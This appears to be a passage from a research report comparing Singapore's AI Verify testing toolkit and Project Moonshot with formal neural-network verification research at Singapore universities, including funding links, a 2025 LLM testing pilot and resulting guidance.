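Testing scales more easily than verification because a tester only has to run the model. The same method works for a small credit model and a very large language model. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that complete verification took a lot of computation even for some networks trained on small photographs or German traffic signs, which limited the precision of their robustness measurements. Tests can also use realistic changes, such as rain or motion blur, that are hard to describe as a simple set of inputs.

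Testing also works without the model's weights, but this is a weaker reason for the toolkit to use it, because users upload the whole model file. A verifier could check many neural networks from that file after converting it to a suitable format. Black-box testing is still more convenient because it also handles decision trees and models with several processing steps.

The image example in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Robustness Toolbox* uses Fashion MNIST, the clothing dataset on which Chinese groups tested NeWise, DualApp and NBC, so scale is not always an obstacle to verification.

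The main argument for proof is that it covers every altered version of an image, which MathWorks' *Verification and Validation for AI* (2024) gives as the reason for using formal methods. A proof also lasts longer than a passed test, because a stronger attack may later succeed where today's failed, but it cannot overturn a correct proof about the same network and input set.

Commercial software can offer both. MathWorks, the American company behind the engineering software MATLAB, has a function that checks whether a network's prediction stays the same for every input between two bounds. This function has been able to use α,β-CROWN since the first release of 2026, according to MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness* documentation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also published a standard in 2023 on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

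AI Verify could do something similar, because outside developers can add tests to the toolkit. PROVERO would probably be the easiest tool from Singapore's universities to add. It also treats the model as a black box, but would give a PAC guarantee instead of an accuracy figure alone.

### Links with the universities

The strongest documented link between AI Verify and Singapore's universities is an institutional one through IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation's parent, which also helps fund the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre's *About Us* puts total funding from IMDA and the National Research Foundation at $50 million, starting in October 2022. The centre became Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to the university's announcement, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

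The Singapore AI Safety Institute works with IMDA on AI evaluation and testing, according to its *About Us* page. Its initial areas of interest also include safe model design, content assurance and governance. Formal verification is not on the list, though it could fit under testing or safe model design.

The institute and the university also share a leader. For a November 2024 event, the Newcastle Research and Innovation Institute (2024) listed Lam Kwok Yan as an associate vice president of the university and executive director of the centre and the institute. This connects the university with IMDA's wider programme, but not with AI Verify's software. No one from the verification groups is documented as having worked on the toolkit.

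The largest project on certified AI, "The Science of Certified AI Systems" at SMU, has a different funder. Jun Sun leads it with a Tier 3 research grant from the Ministry of Education, as Alvin Lee reports for the university. Sun's starting point is that engineers can't repair a faulty neural network line by line as they would an ordinary program. The project and AI Verify both receive public money and aim at trustworthy AI, but that doesn't show that either uses the other's work.

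Yang Liu's group works at the university that hosts the AI Safety Institute, but that alone is not evidence that the two cooperate.

| Connection | Status |
|---|---|
| IMDA funds the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang | Documented |
| The AI Safety Institute works with IMDA on testing | Documented |
| One person holds senior posts at Nanyang and the institute | Documented |
| SMU's certified-AI project and AI Verify both have public funding | Proximity only |
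| AI Verify uses a verifier from a Singapore university | No evidence found |

No official document explains why AI Verify has not adopted a verifier. One plausible reason is that its designers consulted companies, which wanted tests that would work on many kinds of model. Singapore's other public programmes also use practical targets. A*STAR's *Grant Awards* describes a national challenge on computer vision for self-driving vehicles. The goal was to recover at least 80% of a system's original accuracy after a physical attack, which a team can show by experiment without a formal proof.

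### The shift to language models

Since 2024, much of AI Verify's new work has concerned large language models. In May 2024 the AI Verify Foundation launched Project Moonshot, a separate tool for testing applications built on these models. Moonshot uses benchmarks, which are sets of standard questions, and automated red-teaming, which sends the application prompts designed to provoke unwanted answers (AI Verify Foundation, 2024).

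In one sample benchmark question, the application has to classify as true or false a description of nasi lemak as an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The description is false because the dish is Malay. Two Chinese research organisations, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's Damo Academy, were among the contributors to Project Moonshot. This is a documented link with Chinese AI research, but not with the verification groups.

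The 2025 framework extends robustness testing to prompts. A tester replaces words with synonyms, adds typing errors or changes the punctuation, then checks whether the application's score falls. As with images, the result covers only the variations the tester tried.

In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation began a pilot to learn how companies test real applications. It matched 17 organisations that used language models with 16 specialist testing firms, none of them a university. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) reports that companies worried most about inaccurate or unreliable answers. The most common test data were simulated scenarios, used for 10 applications, and data written for the particular application, used for nine. Testers ran standard benchmarks on only five applications.

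Some of the tests resembled robustness testing. The firm Resaro tested an anti-money-laundering assistant by introducing missing values and numerical or logical errors into 100 ordinary queries. PwC tested a tool that drafts emails to bank clients, measuring how similar the drafts were when the inputs stayed the same.

Judging the answers was harder than producing them. Most testers relied on human reviewers or on another language model, and the foundation warns that using a language model needs careful design and human checking. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot provides evidence about testing methods but not about how reliable the 17 applications were.

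The pilot led to official guidance. IMDA published a draft for consultation in 2025 and later released version 1.0 as its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The guidance is voluntary and covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. It describes tests of an application's final output and its separate components. Project Moonshot includes the recommended benchmarks and reports confidence intervals, as the guidance advises. The documented output of the older robustness test does not include these intervals.

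The foundation also opened a longer-running test programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, and now accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. Accreditation covers a firm's competence and finances but does not certify the systems the firm tests.

University researchers have also moved towards language models, but they still work on proofs for smaller networks. The 2025 publications listed by Sun (2026) include papers on certified fairness and bit-flip attacks on quantized networks. They also include a study of whether influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, work on large language models.

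Existing verifiers would be very difficult to extend to a modern chatbot. Its network is far larger than those in the verification tests, and rewording a sentence is not the kind of small numerical change that these verifiers check. It is also unclear what to prove, because no formula defines an accurate medical summary or an offensive joke.

Yedi Zhang, Jun Sun, Jin Song Dong and colleagues proposed a different approach in a 2025 position paper, arguing that trustworthy AI agents need both language models and formal methods. Formal tools can check what a language model produces, and language models can make those tools easier to use, for instance by translating ordinary language into logic. Suppose an agent schedules a company's payments. The language model writes a plan, and a solver checks that the account never goes below zero. If the check fails, the solver identifies the payment that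 would overdraw the account, and the model revises the plan.

The proof in this example is about the plan, so the solver doesn't need to analyse the language model. This avoids the problem of scale, but the result is reliable only if the formal statement of the rule is correct. If the language model also wrote that statement and left out a bank fee, the solver could approve a plan that overdraws the account. A person would still have to check that the statement expresses the right rule.

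A new research programme applies this combination to software. Imperial College London's *Imperial secures two major Singapore grants to drive AI innovation* describes AI for Program Reasoning, a four-year, S$10 million project that Imperial and NUS lead with partners including Singapore Management University (SMU). The project responds to the growing share of code that AI writes. According to SMU's *External Research Grants*, the university's part includes inferring what a program is supposed to do and repairing faulty code together with failed proofs.

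One application in the assurance pilot would suit this research well. The technology company NCS used an AI assistant to restructure existing code, and the testing firm Parasoft checked the new code against security and coding rules. Restructured code should do the same thing as the original, and program verifiers can sometimes prove that it does.
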